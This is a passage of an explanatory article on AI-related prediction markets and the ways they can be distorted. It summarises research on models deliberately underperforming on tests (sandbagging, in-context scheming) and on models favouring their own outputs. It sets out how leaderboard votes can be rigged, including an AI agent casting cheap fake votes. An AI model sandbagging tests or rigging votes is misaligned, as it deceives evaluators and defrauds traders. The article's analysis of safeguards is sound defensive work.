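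Bets on release dates could also affect safety work. Testers could profit by playing down worrying results if they hold Yes contracts, or by exaggerating minor ones if they hold No contracts. There is no sign that this affected the decision on GPT-6.1, but even a small bet can cast doubt on a tester's judgement, which other people have to trust.

### When the trader is an AI

AI models have already bet real money on AI rankings. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 29 series of Kalshi contracts to trade, including a category for AI rankings and industry events, so models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI could trade on contests between their own makers. An AI trader in this position might have advantages and temptations that an ordinary trader lacks.

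An AI trader might have information about its developer's plans. A publicly available model is unlikely to, because its training ended before its release and it usually has no information about later decisions. An agent working inside an AI company is more likely to, because it may read code, test results and launch schedules every day. If it shared its memory with a trading agent, as the work assistant did in the earlier example, the trading agent could use the information to bet, though no such case is known.

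An AI could also bet that it will score badly on a test and then do badly on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (2024), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to fail questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other subjects.

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether models would underperform without being told to. Each model had to answer multiplication questions and came across a document saying that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, and that of OpenAI's o1 from 82% to 62%. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the result shows that models can underperform deliberately, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

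Slight underperformance could be enough to win a bet. If a contract pays when a model answers at least 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the model would normally answer 75, missing six more would settle the contract as No. Chance would also take the score below 70 about one time in ten, so one low score would hardly prove that the model underperformed deliberately.

A model would have difficulty failing a test on purpose to win a bet, because the copy that takes the test is usually separate from the copy that trades, and the two share no memory. The copy taking the test would need to have information about the bet, identify the test that settles it, and have some incentive to increase the trading account's profit. Nobody has documented a model failing a test to win a bet. A developer who had bet against a milestone could cause it to be missed far more easily, by submitting a weaker version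 of the model or waiting until after the deadline.

Interfering with a leaderboard requires less coordination. Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues studied how someone could rig Arena's votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The site hides which model wrote each answer, but the researchers could identify the model with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker could then vote for a chosen model whenever it appeared. In a simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

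*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), by Rui Min and colleagues, found that votes in contests between other models can also help a model's ranking, because each result affects the scores of the two models involved and, through them, the scores of all the others. In tests based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred new ones could raise a model's rank.

If each contract pays $1, manipulating an outcome is profitable when the number of contracts held times the change in probability exceeds the cost. Someone who held 20,000 contracts and could raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points would gain $8,000 on average. If that took a thousand votes, casting them would be profitable at any cost under $8 each, assuming no risk of punishment. An AI agent with a web browser could cast them for much less.

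But both studies measured the attack without all of Arena's defences. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena to add protections such as logins and tests for automated users, and found that these made an attack substantially more expensive. Low liquidity would also make it hard to buy 20,000 contracts cheaply on Kalshi, where total October volume in the top-model market was under $100,000. Rigging votes to win a bet is therefore possible in theory, but there is no known case of it.

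Developers have shaped the leaderboard for other reasons. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before launching Llama 4. Choosing the highest-scoring version raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores of 27 equally good versions varied by luck with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points above the average, close to the gap between Carbon and Argon. Further votes would gradually reduce the advantage, but perhaps not before a contract settled. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

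In April 2025 Meta had also used an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to take second place on Arena. The public version later ranked 32nd. A contract on Meta's rank might have paid out based on a model the public could not use. The motive in both cases was presumably publicity, which is worth far more to a company than anything it could win on these markets.

Finally, a model might favour its own maker. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models judging text tended to score their own writing higher, more so when they were better at recognising it. This would matter directly if AI agents voted on a leaderboard. The finding is only weak evidence about trading, where a model forecasts a result rather than choosing between answers.

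If such a bias did exist, its effect on prices would depend on how many traders used the same model. If traders using one model had 20% of the money in a market, and its forecast for its maker was 10 points too high, they would raise the price by about 2 points. Traders using rival models would partly cancel this out, unless most traders used the same one. Prediction Arena provides little evidence about this bias, since the great majority of its models' settled positions were in weather markets. A simple test would be to give a model the same evidence about a contest between two AI companies twice, with the names swapped the second time, and check whether the forecast changes by more than the evidence justifies.

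### Why distant dates are weak guides

Readers often want to know about AI in five or ten years, but market prices are least reliable that far ahead, partly because of interest. At 4% a year, a guaranteed $1 in five years is worth about $0.82 today.

Interest reduces the number of people willing to trade long-dated contracts. It does not simply make their prices 18% too low, because a Yes contract and a No contract on the same event together cost $1 and so cannot both be underpriced. Someone who is certain that an event will not happen within five years would pay at most $0.82 for No. If Yes trades at $0.15, No costs $0.85, and this person would earn more from a savings account. A price of 15% could therefore persist even if every well-informed trader thought the event impossible.

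The same arithmetic applies to less extreme views. For two people to want opposite sides of a five-year contract, the values they put on Yes and No must add up to at least $1 in today's money:

0.82 × (a + 1 − b) ≥ 1

Here a is the Yes buyer's probability and b is the No buyer's. The two buyers must disagree by about 22 percentage points before both expect to earn more than they would from interest. Anyone whose view is too close to the price has no reason to trade, so the price may mainly reflect the views of people with strong opinions.

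An exchange can fix most of this by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi has done so since 2024, and Polymarket has offered it on some long-dated markets. The problem remains if the rate is lower than what a trader could earn elsewhere, or if the exchange can stop paying interest before settlement.

Interest does nothing about a second problem, which is that money may be worth more or less to people if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Let π be a trader's estimate of the chance, and let k be the value of a dollar in a world with transformative AI compared with a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring interest, the most this trader would pay for Yes is

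price = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

If the trader thinks the chance is 50% but expects AI to make everyone so rich that a dollar matters half as much, k is 0.5 and the price is $0.33. For a contract that pays only if AI has killed everybody, k would be zero, and nobody would pay anything for it. The bias can also raise the price. A translator who expects AI to take their job needs money more in that world, so k might be 2, and the same 50% chance would be worth $0.67. Nobody knows which kind of trader dominates, so a reader cannot correct the price for this bias.

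The two problems can compound each other. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect AI to make them rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. At 8% a year, $1 paid in five years is worth about $0.68 today. A market that pays no interest would therefore become less useful for estimating the likelihood of such AI as people took the possibility more seriously.

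The existing AGI prices are hard to interpret, both for these reasons and because of how the contracts are worded. In December 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026, while traders on Manifold, who use play money, thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before. By spring, Kalshi's price implied a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030. Traders may have changed their views in those few months, or they may have expected OpenAI to announce AGI well before most people would agree that it existed, but the prices alone are not enough to tell which.

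### Remedies

Most of these failures have a fairly specific remedy, and some remedies for one make another worse.

Sealed tests would help with benchmark contracts. An outside body would keep the questions secret, publish the exact setup in advance, and run the test after trading had closed. Developers could not train their models on the answers, nobody could trade on an early result, and there would be no dispute like the one that could arise over ARC-AGI-3's two scores. A model could still fail deliberately. To guard against this, the testers could run several versions of the test without revealing which one counts, and investigate any model that did much worse than on similar tests elsewhere. The outside body's staff would know the questions, so they should not trade either.

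A leaderboard contract can be harder to rig if it settles on the average rank over a month instead of the rank at noon on one day. False votes would then have to continue for weeks, which gives Arena more time to detect them. Kalshi and Polymarket could make this change without anyone's permission.

Independent settlement addresses the company's control over the answer, which matters most for AGI, where current contracts depend on a company's statement about itself. OpenAI and Microsoft recognised a similar problem in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. An event contract could use such a panel's verdict, although its members could then be pressured or bribed. Independent settlement would not help with contracts on release dates, because the company would still control the release itself. OpenAI's decision not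 to release GPT-6.1 Astra would have determined the outcome no matter who settled the contract.

Banning interested traders is the better answer there. An exchange could bar all employees and contractors of an AI company from contracts on its products, without having to establish what each of them knows. Kalshi's checks on customers' employers would make this workable, though an employee could still pass the information to a friend. Polymarket's global platform cannot enforce such a ban while its customers remain pseudonymous. A ban would make prices less accurate because it excludes the traders who know the date. For a product launch this seems a small loss, since the public will learn the answer within weeks anyway.

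If exchanges required each account's owner to disclose which AI model chooses its trades, they could check whether accounts using one developer's model bet unusually often on that developer. They could also see how many accounts use the same model and so might make the same mistake. Owners should disclose this only to the exchange, because other traders may copy public positions. A dishonest owner could lie about the model, so disclosure is more useful for finding unintended bias than for catching cheats.

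Low limits on stakes reduce the reward for every kind of interference. Kalshi sets a position accountability level of $25,000 per contract for each member in these markets. This is normally the point at which the exchange can ask questions and order a trader to stop adding to a position, not an absolute cap. The level is also very high for a market that trades less than $100,000 a month. A limit of $1,000 would remove most of the reason to rig a vote, but it would also give honest traders less reason to research the question, and small markets are slow to correct a false price.

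Panel forecasts avoid several of these problems because nobody has to tie up money for years and nobody gains by changing the outcome. They are probably the best available source for questions about AI in the 2030s. But panel members may have little to lose by being wrong, and they can share the same mistaken view.

In late August, the price of Kalshi's coding contract implied about a 60% chance that Anthropic would lead LiveBench on December 31, while a panel of eight people whom 商傳媒 describes as experts gave a median of 35%. The panel put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7% and the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. Seven of the eight thought the most likely cause of an upset was a new OpenAI model built for coding. Four months' interest is far too little to explain a 25-point gap, so at least one of the forecasts was substantially wrong. If the panel was right, No contracts costing about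 $0.40 were worth $0.65. Readers won't be able to tell from the settlement which forecast was better, since either result is quite possible under both. Judging that would take a record of both forecasts over dozens of contracts, which the monthly and weekly leaderboard markets could supply within a year.
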